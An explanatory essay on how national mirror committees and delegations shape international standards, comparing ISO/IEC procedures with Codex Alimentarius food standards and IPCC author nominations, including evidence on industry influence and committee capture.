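# How national mirror committees shape the content of international technical standards

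## How a national committee's view reaches an international text

A technical standard is a written agreement on how to make, measure, test or manage something. Standards set the size of A4 paper and the dimensions of shipping containers, for example. Many of the standards used worldwide come from two private organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology. Volunteers rather than staff write the standards in hundreds of committees, mostly on their employers' time, and countries then vote on the result.

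A national mirror committee is the group in one country that follows an international standards committee. It decides the country's position on each draft, who will help write it, and how the country votes. The Standards Council of Canada, in *SCC Directives Part 1* (2023), gives every Canadian mirror committee the same scope as the international committee it follows. A Canadian committee needs at least eight volunteers, who might come from a manufacturer, a testing laboratory, a ministry, a union or a university. Americans call the same group a technical advisory group, the term used in the American National Standards Institute's *Guide for U.S. Delegates to ISO and IEC Meetings*.

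Outsiders usually enter the standards system through a mirror committee. The European Trade Union Confederation covers unfinished AI standards in its *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), but because the drafts are confidential, it has to refer readers who want details to their national standards bodies.

### One member per country

ISO's statutes allow one member body per country and give each member body one vote. ISO has 173 national members in three categories, and only full members vote. Companies and individuals cannot join. Each member is its country's national standards body, such as BSI in the United Kingdom, DIN in Germany or ANSI in the United States, and these bodies host the mirror committees. The IEC works the same way. When ISO and the IEC run a committee together, a country with a separate member in each still sends one delegation and casts one vote. The rule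 that countries, not firms or individuals, take part, comment and vote is called the national delegation principle.

Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz (2023), in *Resilience in Technical Standardization*, recount how delegations from 25 countries founded ISO at a conference in London in 1946, and how its early committees harmonised existing national standards. It made sense for national delegations to negotiate this work. ISO began to write international standards directly in the 1960s and stopped calling them "Recommendations" in 1971, but it kept the principle of national representation. Defenders of this principle argue that one vote per country keeps any single national body from dominating and protects ISO against capture by particular countries.

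That defence deserves some caution because the study draws on eleven interviews with current and former ISO officials, who are not the people most likely to criticise ISO's constitution. Delimatsis and colleagues also record the complaint from non-governmental organisations that private industry, especially from rich countries, dominates the decisions in practice. An equal vote does not address that complaint, which is about who sits in each national delegation and who can afford to attend.

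For ISO 26000, its 2010 guidance on social responsibility, ISO used a working group of experts from six stakeholder groups, who acted in their own capacity instead of representing national bodies. Non-governmental organisations called this a major improvement and asked ISO to extend it to similar subjects, but ISO has not used the method before or since. A review begun in 2008 confirmed participation through national bodies and produced ISO's guidance on how those bodies should consult within their own countries.

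The guidance recommends a mirror committee "whenever possible" but leaves each national body free to reach its position by other means. The reviewers had surveyed about 100 full members. Of the 41 that replied, 40 had an internal procedure for setting up mirror committees. The members that did not reply may well lack one, so the figure is better evidence of how the active countries work than of how all of them do.

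### The stages of a standard

ISO/IEC (2026) replaced the 2024 edition of the Directives, Part 1, and its separate supplements with the first single set of drafting procedures for both organisations. Older handbooks, including some that national bodies still circulate, give deadlines that no longer apply.

Before any drafting starts, a country chooses how closely to follow a committee. A participating member, or P-member, must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings. An observing member, or O-member, receives the documents and may comment and attend meetings. The choice matters less late in the process, because every full member may vote on the last two drafts whatever its status. A P-member that misses a required ballot and does not answer a reminder satisfactorily within four weeks automatically becomes an O-member.

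Work begins with a proposal from a national body, the committee's secretariat (the national body that administers the committee), another committee, or certain outside organisations with a formal link to the committee. The P-members then have twelve weeks to vote, which the committee's chair can shorten to eight. During this time the mirror committee decides whether the country wants the standard and whether anybody at home has the time to help write it. To pass, a proposal needs a two-thirds majority and promises of experts from four or five P-members. A mirror committee that starts a project itself has to supply an outline or, preferably, a first draft, and name a project leader.

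The next stage is the working draft. The international committee hands the project to a working group, a smaller body of named experts, who exchange drafts until they agree. The mirror committee has no vote at this stage and no formal right to comment. It can only appoint good experts, listen to their reports and tell them what it thinks. Experts, rather than countries, therefore settle much of the text's structure and vocabulary.

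The committee draft is the first version sent to the whole committee, which has eight weeks to comment by default and sixteen at most. ISO and the IEC regard this as the principal stage for national comments. There is no ballot. Each mirror committee reviews the text, agrees on its comments and submits them through its national standards body. The secretariat compiles all the national comments within four weeks of the deadline, and the committee has to respond to every one. If the chair sees no consensus among the P-members, another draft is circulated.

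A committee can also skip the committee draft stage. The chair decides this with the secretariat and the leader of the project or working group, normally after the working group's experts have confirmed that they agree. A mirror committee that waits for the committee draft before reading the text closely may therefore never receive one.

The enquiry draft, which ISO calls a Draft International Standard and the IEC a Committee Draft for Vote, goes to every national body for a twelve-week vote. The mirror committee must choose yes, no or abstention, and may attach comments. A no vote counts only if it comes with technical reasons. A yes vote cannot be conditional, so a committee that likes a draft except for one clause has to decide whether to vote no because of that clause. While the ballot is open, the rules forbid formal discussion of the text in official meetings, and each country decides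 largely on its own. Afterwards the comments usually go back to the working group, which revises the text.

If the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, ISO or the IEC publishes it. If it needs changes, the revised text goes out as a final draft for a six-week vote, in which the mirror committee can only accept or reject it. If the final draft passes, it is published within six weeks. Any technical comments go into an archive under the heading "noted for future consideration", and the next revision may be years away. If the project doesn't reach the final vote within 36 months, plus one possible extension of up to a year, ISO or the IEC cancels it.

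### Experts and delegates

An engineer may attend both a working group and its parent committee. Her country appoints her to the working group as an expert, but she speaks for herself there, whereas in the parent committee she is a delegate and speaks for her country.

Under the American instructions to delegates, anyone who takes the floor speaks for the entire delegation, and members settle their differences beforehand in private. The head of delegation casts the vote. If an issue comes up on which the country has no position, ANSI advises the head of delegation to request a recess or ask the committee to postpone the matter. In its guidance, ISO likewise expects a delegation to speak "with one voice".

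Leaving the national decision to the vote lets experts look for the best technical answer, which would be hard if each had to consult their national committee before conceding a point. Countries then judge whether they can accept the answer. ISO describes the result as a double level of consensus, among experts during the drafting and among countries at the vote.

The experts' independence is less clear. Their national body appoints them, and ISO wants them to know the national position, to minimize conflict. ANSI strongly encourages US experts to align with that position where they can. Canada requires its experts to sit on the mirror committee and to report back to it within two weeks of a meeting. Still, the international rules do not stop an expert from supporting a sentence that her country later votes against, and a mirror committee that hears nothing from its experts may discover the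 disagreement only when the draft arrives.

The working group usually deals with the comments on its own text. A country with no expert in the group therefore has to rely on its written comment to persuade people who have already considered the wording and chosen it.

### One comment, from a hospital to the published text

Suppose a working group is drafting a standard for testing AI systems that read X-ray images. The standard, the country and the people are invented, but the procedure is real, and its national part follows Canada's rules. The committee draft contains the sentence "The developer should test the system before release." A hospital physicist sits on the mirror committee of one P-member. She has seen such a system lose accuracy after her hospital bought a new X-ray machine, and she thinks one test before release is too little.

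She has six weeks to comment on the mirror committee's online platform, because the national body sets its deadline two weeks before the international one. Her comment asks for a new test after "any change to the imaging equipment". A committee member from a software company objects that a new cable would count as a change. The chair, who has to turn everybody's remarks into a single national position, suggests "any change to the imaging equipment that can alter the images", and both accept. If they had kept disagreeing, the national body probably would not have submitted the comment, because ISO asks national bodies for the national consensus, not a list of their members' remarks.

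The national standards body reviews the position and submits it on the form that ISO and IEC committees use for comments. The form has columns for the clause, the type of comment (general, technical or editorial), the reason and the proposed new wording. The proposed wording deserves the most care, because a working group may have several hundred comments to get through in a few days, and if a comment offers a usable sentence, the group only has to approve it.

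The secretariat puts the physicist's comment into one file with those of the other countries, and the working group reaches it some weeks later. Its experts see the problem, but one of them, who works for a developer, points out that a developer has no way of knowing when a hospital buys a machine. The physicist is not at the meeting, but another expert from her country, who has read her explanation, suggests that the developer should at least tell hospitals which changes matter. The group records the comment as partly accepted, and the sentence now reads: "The developer shall test the system before release and shall state which changes to the imaging equipment require a new test." The change from "should" to "shall", which in a standard turns a recommendation into a requirement, came from a different country's comment on the same line.

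The enquiry draft replaces the mirror committee's proposed duty to repeat the test with a duty to inform. The committee can vote yes and comment again, or vote no and give its reasons. It decides that the new sentence is good enough and votes yes. Nobody else objects to the sentence during the enquiry, and it goes into the published standard.

The working group would not have discussed the physicist's point if she had first raised it at the final draft. And if her country had appointed no expert, the group might have rejected the comment because of the fair objection about what developers can know.

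### Codex and the IPCC

Researchers have closely studied two other international systems in which national views feed into a common text. In the Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex), a body of the UN's food and health agencies (FAO and WHO), governments agree on food standards, such as the permitted level of a contaminant in rice. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments commission and approve reports on the state of knowledge about climate change. Each system has its own equivalent of the national mirror committee.

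| | ISO and IEC | Codex | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| National group | Mirror committee | National Codex committee, in many countries | No standard form; some countries have a national IPCC committee |
| Link to the international body | National standards body, often private | Codex contact point, usually a government office | Focal point, a government office |
| Who speaks for the country | A delegation that the mirror committee chooses | A government delegation | A government delegation |
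| Who drafts | Experts in working groups | Member countries, through committees and working groups | Scientists, many of whom focal points have nominated |
| How countries decide | Comments, then ballots | Consensus, with a vote in the Commission if that fails | Consensus, line by line for the summary for policymakers |
| What comes out | A voluntary standard | A food standard, guideline or code of practice | An assessment of knowledge |

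In Codex Alimentarius, national delegations speak for their governments. According to its *Information for delegates*, the head of delegation normally takes the floor, members speak before observers, and late written comments may not get full consideration because other delegations have had no time to consult on them. An ISO delegation, by contrast, can consist entirely of company employees accredited by a private association. Governments may belong to the mirror committee, and in some countries the national standards body is a government agency, but ISO's rules do not require a government's consent to the national position.

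The IPCC differs in a more basic way because it sets no standards. Its delegations argue over how to state what is known and with what confidence, and no factory has to change its production line as a result. Evidence from the IPCC therefore helps show whose knowledge gets into a text, but it is of little help in understanding how firms behave when the text will cost them money, for which Codex is the closer comparison.

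### Why the texts matter

Under ISO's statutes, ISO standards are recommendations that each member is free to follow or ignore. Any binding force they have comes from how other people use them.

Trade law gives international standards some of their influence over national rules. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges member governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose (Article 2.4). The agreement does not name ISO, though Delimatsis and colleagues judge it to be among the organisations most likely to qualify as a source of such standards. A sister agreement on food safety does name Codex. A government that departs from the international text may therefore have to justify itself to its trading partners,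 and a country that ignored the drafting can end up with the result as the starting point for its own rules.

Since 1985 the European Union has often written the essential requirements into a law and left the technical detail to standards. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested for this purpose. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Firms may prove compliance in some other way, but few will want to when they can follow the standard, so one sentence in it can determine what the law requires in practice for most of the market.

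### The two AI committees

Two committees use this process to write standards for artificial intelligence. The worldwide one is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, subcommittee 42 of the joint committee that ISO and the IEC run for information technology. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) describes the subcommittee's field as the entire AI ecosystem, from basic terms and data to trustworthiness and applications. According to ISO, the subcommittee was created in 2017, and ANSI holds its secretariat. Twenty-six outside organisations have the closest form of liaison with it, including Consumers International, the OECD, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. They may comment and send experts to the working groups, but cannot vote.

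CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the European committee for AI standards. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, also work through one national member per country. They set up JTC 21 in 2021, mainly to write the harmonised standards for the EU's 2024 AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended. One of these standards is CEN and CENELEC's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), or EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 in *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity, because the standard must also be cited in the Official Journal.

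National committees mirror JTC 21, as they do other technical committees. DIN names a joint German committee on artificial intelligence as responsible for a planned report on how the AI Act standards fit together. In Britain, BSI invited public comments through its committee ART/1 on a proposal titled *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, for a report with the same purpose. The United Kingdom has left the EU, but BSI remains a member of CEN and CENELEC, so a British committee still helps to write standards that support EU law.

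Under the Vienna Agreement, which ISO and CEN approved in 1991, either organisation can lead on a text that both then put to a vote, so a single document can become an international and a European standard. ISO members may ignore an ISO standard, but CEN and CENELEC members must adopt a European standard as a national standard. This duty is printed on the cover of drafts such as CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went to the members for enquiry in May 2026.

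In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) also decided to skip the final vote on some JTC 21 texts when the enquiry result is positive, to get the AI Act standards out sooner. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. Comments from such an enquiry are left for the next version of the standard, so a mirror committee that saves its objections for the enquiry cannot change the version that companies will use first.

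## Choosing who sits on the committee and in the delegation

A national committee's comments are limited by what its members know. In the X-ray example, the committee made the comment about new imaging equipment because one of its members was a hospital physicist. A committee of software companies might never have thought of it. ISO lets its national bodies choose committee members, and Codex lets governments choose their delegations, so the rules differ from country to country.

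### Seats on the national committee

*SCC Directives Part 3* (2023) sets out the Standards Council of Canada's rules for mirror committees that outside organisations run on its behalf. It divides members into eight categories: industry and commerce, government, consumers and the public interest, labour, universities and research bodies, testing and certification bodies, non-governmental organisations, and organisations that develop standards. A committee "shall" represent Canadian interests but only "should" represent every relevant category, and there are no quotas. A committee of the minimum size, eight members, could therefore consist entirely of manufacturers without breaking a rule, although the Council could still refuse to set it up.

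The categories are based on the type of organisation, not on who funds its work. A professor whose laboratory depends on grants from a software company counts as academic. An insurer, which might want a strict standard because it pays for accidents, is in the same category as the manufacturer.

FAO's *Enhancing participation in Codex activities*, a training package for governments, contains a model membership for national Codex committees: the relevant ministries, consumer organisations, manufacturers, farmers, traders, universities, research institutes and recognised experts. A government that gave one seat to each entry would favour business over consumers, because manufacturers, farmers and traders would hold three seats and consumer organisations one.

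In Canada, anyone who wants a seat applies online to the Standards Council, which decides. The organisation that runs the committee may suggest people but can't admit them, which is sensible because it may have its own stake in the standard. FAO advises governments to advertise a new committee, invite nominations and choose by published criteria, such as a record of work on Codex issues, expertise, and the time to attend meetings and comment on documents. This approach is reasonable, but it is easier for a trade association with a full-time regulatory officer than for a patients' group. Canada also allows a member who ignores three ballots in a row to be removed, which keeps the committee working but is hardest on the volunteers with the least time.

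Canadian committee members are unpaid and are not charged a fee. In the United States, the organisations that run the technical advisory groups commonly charge an annual fee, which is minor for a large company but may be more than a small charity can afford. Even when membership is free, an employer has to be willing to let the member spend working hours on it.

The choice of chair matters because the chair drafts the national position. If there is more than one candidate, Canadian members rank them in a secret ballot, and the Council approves the winner, who may serve for at most nine years. The chair and vice-chairs may not all come from a single organisation. But an outside organisation that runs a committee may instead pick the chair under its own policies, which partly makes up for its lack of control over admission. For Codex committees, FAO suggests either electing the chair or appointing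 the official who serves as the country's Codex contact point.

### Seats in the delegation

The chair of a Canadian mirror committee proposes the head of delegation, and the Council approves the choice. If only one member can attend, that member automatically becomes the head. A company engineer who is the only Canadian at a meeting therefore speaks for Canada, but she has to defend the agreed position.

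FAO tells countries that the head of a Codex delegation must be a government official or someone under contract to represent the government's views. Company staff may join the delegation. FAO recommends balancing consumer groups, industry and the professions "where feasible and practical", and wants outside organisations to be ready to disclose their membership and how they reach their positions. Their representatives should not negotiate for the country without the head's express permission, and the head can ask them to withdraw if they damage the delegation's work.

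*Attendance at Codex sessions* (2024), from New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries, turns similar advice into conditions for advisers, its term for everyone in the delegation from outside government. Advisers sign a statement of the conditions, promise to act in good faith and promote New Zealand's interests, and may not vote or address the meeting unless the head of delegation asks them to speak. Before accepting any advisers, the head considers whether the delegation needs their views during the session or could get them just as well beforehand through consultation or written comments, and how many people a balanced delegation requires.

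The second of these tests is the most useful because it distinguishes what a firm knows from whether it attends. But advisers pay their own way, so the head of delegation can only balance the interests of those who can afford to travel.

### What the participant lists show

Codex publishes the names and affiliations of the people who attend its meetings, so researchers can count them. ISO's public pages show which countries belong to a committee but not who sits in each delegation. The best numbers on delegations therefore come from food standards, although critics have made similar complaints about JTC 21, the European AI committee.

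Counts of who attends Codex meetings began with *Cracking the Codex*, a 1993 report by Avery, Drake and Lang for the National Food Alliance, a British coalition of public-interest groups. Of the 2,578 participants in Codex meetings between 1989 and 1991, 660, or about a quarter, represented industry. The share was 41% in the committee on additives and 47% in the committee on nutrition and special foods. In 1995, the WTO agreements gave Codex texts weight in trade disputes, which made it more important who attended.

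The nutrition committee has since spent more than a decade revising its standard for follow-up formula, a milk product for babies over six months old and for young children. Between 2009 and 2019 it met eleven times, and 134 of the 189 Codex members attended at least once. Of the 37 members that attended nine or more sessions, 30 (81%) brought someone from the private sector. That percentage is the share of delegations with any private participant, not the share of delegates who worked for companies. On average, people from companies made up 73% of the French delegation and 68% of the German one. Among all participants, including observers, 42% represented private interests. This is close to the share in *Cracking the Codex*, though the two counts may not have classified people in a comparable way.

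A narrower count of the same committee, for 2015 to 2019, includes only members of national delegations. Officials from ministries other than health made up 37.2%, the food industry 28.5%, health ministries 21.9% and civil society 1.1%. In at least four delegations, the only member came from industry. FAO's guidance on heads of delegation allows this only if the government hired the person to represent its views, and the lists don't show whether it did.

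In *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health*, Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) studied the Codex food labelling committee's guidelines on front-of-pack nutrition labels, the simplified labels that show shoppers at a glance whether a food is healthy. They counted participants at the five meetings held between 2016 and 2023 and analysed 60 documents to see who had argued for what.

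On average, 59.8% of the members of national delegations came from ministries other than health, 13.5% from health ministries, 16.1% from industry and 0.9% from civil society. About six of 61 countries per meeting gave industry at least half of their seats. Costa Rica, Malaysia and Mozambique each had a delegation made up only of industry members, and Costa Rica was also co-chairing the group that drafted the guidelines. Some companies had people in many delegations at once. Nine people from Coca-Cola attended the 2019 meeting, five of them in the delegations of Argentina, Australia, Chile, India and Mexico.

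The 59.8% includes officials from food and drug standards bodies, whose work is partly to protect consumers, so it doesn't measure how many delegates cared mainly about trade. The 2023 meeting took place after Codex had adopted the guidelines, and industry's attendance fell sharply that year. For observers, who may speak but not vote, the abstract gives industry's share as 84.2% and the body of the article gives it as 63.1%. Leaving out intergovernmental organisations would raise the lower figure to about 87%, so that doesn't explain the gap. The lower figure is safer because it comes with a full breakdown, with 27.8% for intergovernmental organisations and 9.1% for civil society. On either figure, industry observers greatly outnumbered the consumer and health groups.

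### What industry asked for and what it got

A head count shows who could have influenced a text. To find out who did, one has to compare the requests with the result.

The front-of-pack guidelines are a good test because early representation was so uneven. *Policy implications of Codex Alimentarius guidelines on nutrition labelling* (Shats, Berasi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first electronic working group had 20 observers, 14 representing the food industry and four representing consumers or public health. Public health groups feared that the guidelines would stop governments from requiring strong labels.

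Much of the dispute was about warnings. Chile requires a black label shaped like a stop sign on foods high in sugar, salt or saturated fat, which deliberately singles out those products. The International Dairy Federation and FoodDrinkEurope, two industry observers, wanted the guidelines to be "non-discriminatory", and makers of juice and groceries opposed graphics that could frighten consumers. Consumers International, by contrast, wanted the guidelines to state explicitly that warnings such as "high in sugar" count as front-of-pack labels.

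In 2021 the European Union and its member states proposed a principle that labels should be "objective and non-discriminatory". If Codex had adopted it, a government opposed to warning labels could have cited it against Chile in a trade dispute. The committee rejected the proposal. Delegates pointed out that Codex had never defined the term, that trade law already dealt with discrimination, and that a nutrition label is meant to distinguish between foods. The adopted definition covers symbols, graphics and text about individual nutrients, which could include warnings, but it doesn't mention them. The committee also left out the sentence that Consumers International wanted.

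The requests and results on the other main points, from the accounts of Boatwright and colleagues and Shats and colleagues, were similarly mixed.

| Point in dispute | Industry and governments on its side | Consumer and health groups and governments on their side | Text adopted in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Labels must not discriminate between foods | Warnings count as front-of-pack labels | No rule on discrimination; warnings neither named nor excluded |
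| Compulsion | Labels stay voluntary | Labels are compulsory on unhealthy packaged foods | Voluntary or mandatory, as national law decides |
| Exempt foods | Exempt foods for special diets, and leave sports foods to each country | Cover sports foods and many foods for young children | Formula and special medical foods excluded; countries decide on the rest |

The exemption for formula suited its makers, but the International Baby Food Action Network, which defends breastfeeding, also wanted it, because a favourable label could help to sell formula. Health groups welcomed the committee's change to another passage. Under earlier drafts, governments were to develop their labels in "collaboration" with industry and others. Under the final text, the work is "government led", with consultation. The committee did not add the explicit safeguard against conflicts of interest that some observers had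 requested.

Shats and colleagues call the guidelines an important victory for public health, while Boatwright and colleagues conclude that rich countries, non-health ministries and corporations had a disproportionate influence. Both groups write from a public health point of view, so their disagreement doesn't come from opposing attitudes to industry. On the text itself, Shats and colleagues have the better case, since the committee rejected or diluted what industry wanted on each point in the table. But the text's flexibility also suits governments that prefer weak labels, so industry can still get what it wants in individual countries. The dairy federation had itself asked for principles that were "high level and not too specific".

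The formula standard went less well for health groups on cross-promotion, the practice of giving infant formula and follow-up milk nearly identical packaging so that advertising for one sells the other. Many countries where the practice had caused trouble, including India, Nigeria and Sudan, wanted the standard to prohibit it. The United States objected that Codex had no definition of the term, and the EU, Argentina, New Zealand and the industry association thought the ban too prescriptive. In 2019 Australia offered other wording, and eleven delegations that had backed the ban, including Burkina Faso and Mali, then agreed to drop the term "in the spirit of compromise". The new text omits the term but still forbids images, statements and numbers that link the products.

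Companies could get this result without being in a delegation. Burkina Faso and Mali were represented by government ministries when they changed their positions, and the EU sent no private-sector delegates between 2009 and 2019. Industry did not win everything in that committee. Its association had argued for a minimum of 1.65 grams of protein per 100 kilocalories, but the committee set 1.8. By the end of 2019 the committee had also agreed to prohibit added sucrose and fructose in the product for children over one.

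### The case for letting companies in

A company that makes a product knows things about it that nobody else does, such as what the factory can measure, how the product fails and what a new test would cost. Without this knowledge, the people writing the standard may ask for something impossible or useless, which firms will ignore because most standards are voluntary. FAO makes part of this argument when it says industry associations have expertise in processing and distribution that can make a country's position more credible.

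On this view, governments make the decision, with information from companies. *Who influences nutrition policy space using international trade and investment agreements?*, an analysis of interest groups in food policy, lists several ways companies can influence Codex but treats the country delegations as the decision-makers. The government appoints the head of delegation and approves the national position, and the advisers have no vote. Bringing them into the delegation may even make their influence easier to see. Unlike a lobbyist who visits the minister, they are named on a public list and, in New Zealand, have signed a promise of good conduct.

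Peru's asparagus industry is a good example of the arrangement working. In the late 1990s a technical committee brought together growers, exporters, laboratories and ministries. Peru sent an official to the Codex committee on fresh fruits and vegetables, with two advisers from the exporters' associations, to propose changes to the draft asparagus standard. Peru later won support for changes in the full Commission too. Because the growers had taken part, they quickly adopted the matching national standard. By 2003 asparagus exports were worth US$206 million, nearly a quarter of Peru's agricultural exports. The account in FAO's training package comes partly from the Peruvian export agency that ran the project, so it probably gives little space to failures. Growers, exporters and the government also wanted much the same thing from the standard, which makes it an easier case than a label meant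 to get people to buy less of a product.

In *An Unwelcome Seat at the Table*, George (2018) sees a pressing need to control the undue influence of large food companies on public health rules. Boatwright and colleagues want governments to keep companies out of delegations or allow far fewer of them in.

The studies of Codex test only part of this defence. They show that some delegations consisted only of industry, so governments do not always lead. Participant lists cannot show whether governments decide independently when they do lead, because the argument takes place beforehand, in national meetings that leave few public records. Codex also prefers consensus to voting, so what a delegation says in a session matters more than its formal vote.

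No one has directly tested the claim that companies hold the data. The formula dispute shows that data can come from parties with an interest in the outcome. Several governments supported a higher carbohydrate limit by citing an international expert group, whose report Nestlé, Danone, Abbott and other formula makers had helped to fund. But companies also disagreed with one another, and a committee can learn a good deal from such disagreements. Dairy producers wanted more protein in the product, while other manufacturers wanted less.

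If companies do hold the data, somebody should hear them, but they can supply their figures in writing or at a national meeting, as New Zealand's second test implies, without joining the country's delegation. An adviser sitting beside the official is useful, though, when a technical question comes up in the session that the official can't answer.

The defence is weaker for ISO and the IEC, where the national position doesn't need government backing. If a mirror committee is unbalanced, the national standards body could correct the result, but it mostly checks procedure. The balance of the committee therefore matters more in ISO than in Codex, although nearly all the research is on Codex.

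### How to recognise a captured committee

A committee is captured when its output serves one interest because that interest controls its membership, information or procedure. Companies can capture a committee, but so can a ministry, a profession or a campaign group. A committee with many company members may still be free of capture.

The strongest evidence of capture comes from comparing the comments on a draft with the next draft. If one side's requests are repeatedly adopted while the others' are refused without a technical reason, the committee has probably been captured. The front-of-pack guidelines do not fit this pattern. Drafts in ISO and the IEC are often confidential, so an outsider may have to ask a member of the mirror committee or the national standards body for the comments and replies. A refusal to share them proves nothing, but a national body that can't say what happened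 to its consumer members' comments is not watching closely for capture.

A membership list is more informative when it includes employers and sources of funding. At one session of the nutrition committee, eleven of Vietnam's 21 delegates were listed without an organisation. An internet search linked five of them to industry, which brought the number of industry delegates to twelve. In another case, one person attended for a Russian business association in 2016 and for the Russian government from 2017 to 2019. FAO advises against serving on two delegations at the same session, but its advice doesn't cover a change of employer between sessions. People change jobs for ordinary reasons, so one such move means little, but several on the same committee would deserve an explanation.

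Separate seats can also belong to the same few firms. The formula industry's observer in Codex is an association of 22 associations. Nestlé belonged to all 22, Abbott to 19 and Danone to 17. Canada sensibly counts the votes of several members from one organisation as a single vote, but this would not stop three trade associations with the same paying members from voting separately. An outsider should ask who funds each organisation and who funds the research the committee relies on. If every study on a disputed point has the same sponsor and nobody has asked for other studies, that sponsor controls the committee's information on that point.

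Capture is easiest to miss when it happens through procedure, because no one has to do anything improper. The Codex labelling committee first considered front-of-pack labels in 2016, under the agenda item "Other Business and Future Work". A consumer association complained that government nutrition specialists had stayed away because nothing on the agenda concerned nutrition. Boatwright and colleagues found no record of the complaint in the meeting report. Vague agenda titles, late papers and objections left out of the minutes all favour members who are paid to follow the work full-time.

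Moving a subject to a different committee can have the same effect. Hinton (2023) studied a regional plan for front-of-pack labels that began as health policy and then moved to the region's standards process, for individual states to adopt. The plan's public health origins became obscured there, and the process favoured corporations and people who already knew how it worked. Industry delayed the policy, weakened it and got around it.

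## Nominating the experts who write

Delegates argue over a text that experts have drafted, so a country's choice of experts can matter as much as its choice of delegates. Unlike ISO and the IEC, the IPCC publishes a list of its authors with their country, citizenship and institution, and researchers have counted these authors for years.

Every five to eight years, hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess what others have published for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and how people can adapt, and Working Group III ways to cut emissions. Each group writes a very long report and a short summary for policymakers. The panel has completed six assessments since 1990, and authors are now drafting the seventh.

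### The national search

Governments first agree on the outline of each report, which sets its chapters. The IPCC's secretariat then asks government focal points and observer organisations, such as universities and non-profit groups admitted to the panel's meetings, to nominate people for three roles. Coordinating lead authors run a chapter, lead authors write its sections, and review editors check that the authors deal properly with comments.

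Earlier calls stayed open for roughly three months. The call for the seventh assessment opened in early March 2025, and PreventionWeb's *Call for nominations* gave the deadline as 10 April, so a focal point that did not already know its country's climate scientists had about five weeks to find them.

The UK government's *Contributing to the IPCC* explains that the focal point, a team in the energy ministry, announces each call for experts on the government's website and nominates the scientists who apply and meet the selection criteria. Hughes notes in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a paper for the designers of a similar panel on drug-resistant infections, that some governments make their own selection while others pass on every name they receive.

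A government can also select experts for the wrong reasons. Standring, in a chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's *Part II* (2022), warns that institutes may compete over who has the real expertise, and that officials may ask whether a scientist is likely to agree with government policy. His evidence comes from the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, so it is a good reason to look for these problems in climate assessment but doesn't show how common they are there.

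The British search used to be much narrower. Hughes, who has studied the IPCC since 2008 and interviewed more than 40 people about it, learned that in the early years many nominees were scientists whom officials already knew through research contracts with the environment ministry. They came mostly from a few institutions, especially the Met Office's Hadley Centre and the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. Officials did not need to exclude scientists outside this network, who might never have heard of the call for nominations. The ministry now advertises widely, but the same institutions still supply a disproportionate share of British authors.

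Many governments nominated nobody for the IPCC's fourth assessment, which was finished in 2007. When the IPCC surveyed its focal points, only about half of those in developing countries and economies in transition (mostly former communist states) had submitted any names, compared with more than 90% in developed countries. Some scientists whose own government did not help were nominated through an international organisation or the focal point of a richer country.

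Hughes, in *Governments*, traces the difference mainly to money and staff, but also to which agency houses the focal point. In developing countries it is more often the meteorological service, and in developed countries an environment or climate department. Staff at a weather service know their country's meteorologists but may not know the economists and agricultural scientists whom Working Groups II and III need. Scientists from developing countries complained to the InterAcademy Council, which reviewed the IPCC in 2010, that their focal points either did not know the right people or cared more about politics than qualifications.

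Australia and New Zealand are at the other extreme, with about five times the global average number of authors in the first four IPCC assessments, according to Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar. Both have established procedures for finding nominees and have long had members on the IPCC's bureau. They also have strong climate research and native English speakers, so it is unclear how much a good search for nominees achieves by itself.

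### How the bureau chooses

Focal points and observers propose names, and the bureau chooses among them. Governments elect the bureau's roughly 40 experts at the start of each assessment, and small teams of staff, called technical support units, help them compare the candidates. The bureau chose 831 of 3,598 nominees for the fifth assessment and 721 of 2,858 for the sixth. For the seventh it chose 664, from a pool that the research network Earth System Governance puts at 3,771. The share chosen fell from 25% in the sixth to 18% in the seventh.

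Expertise comes first, because every heading in the outline needs somebody who knows the subject. The staff compare nominees by their publications and by scores such as the h-index, which rises as a scientist publishes more papers and others cite them more often. The rules then require a range of scientific views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and people with IPCC experience. Each chapter should have at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more.

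Besides considering the names it receives, the bureau looks for regional experts to fill gaps, and it may adjust the measures of expertise to suit conditions in a region. When Working Group I presented its list for the fifth assessment, the full bureau asked it to reconsider the geographical balance. The rule on newcomers also got more attention in that round, after the release of emails from the Climatic Research Unit strengthened suspicions that a few long-standing authors kept critical research out of the reports.

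These corrections have changed who writes. Men from North America and Western Europe dominated the first assessment, in which 8% of authors were women. From the second assessment to the fifth, an average of 28% of authors came from developing countries. Standring puts the share from the global south in the sixth assessment at a little over a third, though part of the increase came from a drop in the number of Americans.

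*IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, an analysis by the climate news site Carbon Brief that Eco-Business republished, found that 42% of the assessment's authors work at institutions in the global south, the highest share for any assessment, and that 46% are women. Europe has more than 200 authors, South America around 80 and Africa around 70. Among countries, Britain has the most with 59, followed by the United States with 55, Australia with 34, Germany with 32 and China with 29.

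The share depends on what one counts. Half of the authors are citizens of countries in the global south. The IPCC reports 51% from developing countries and economies in transition, a group that includes some European states. Thirteen authors work at Saudi institutions, including one at the oil company Saudi Aramco, but only five of them are Saudi citizens. Of the 59 at British institutions, 28 are citizens of other countries.

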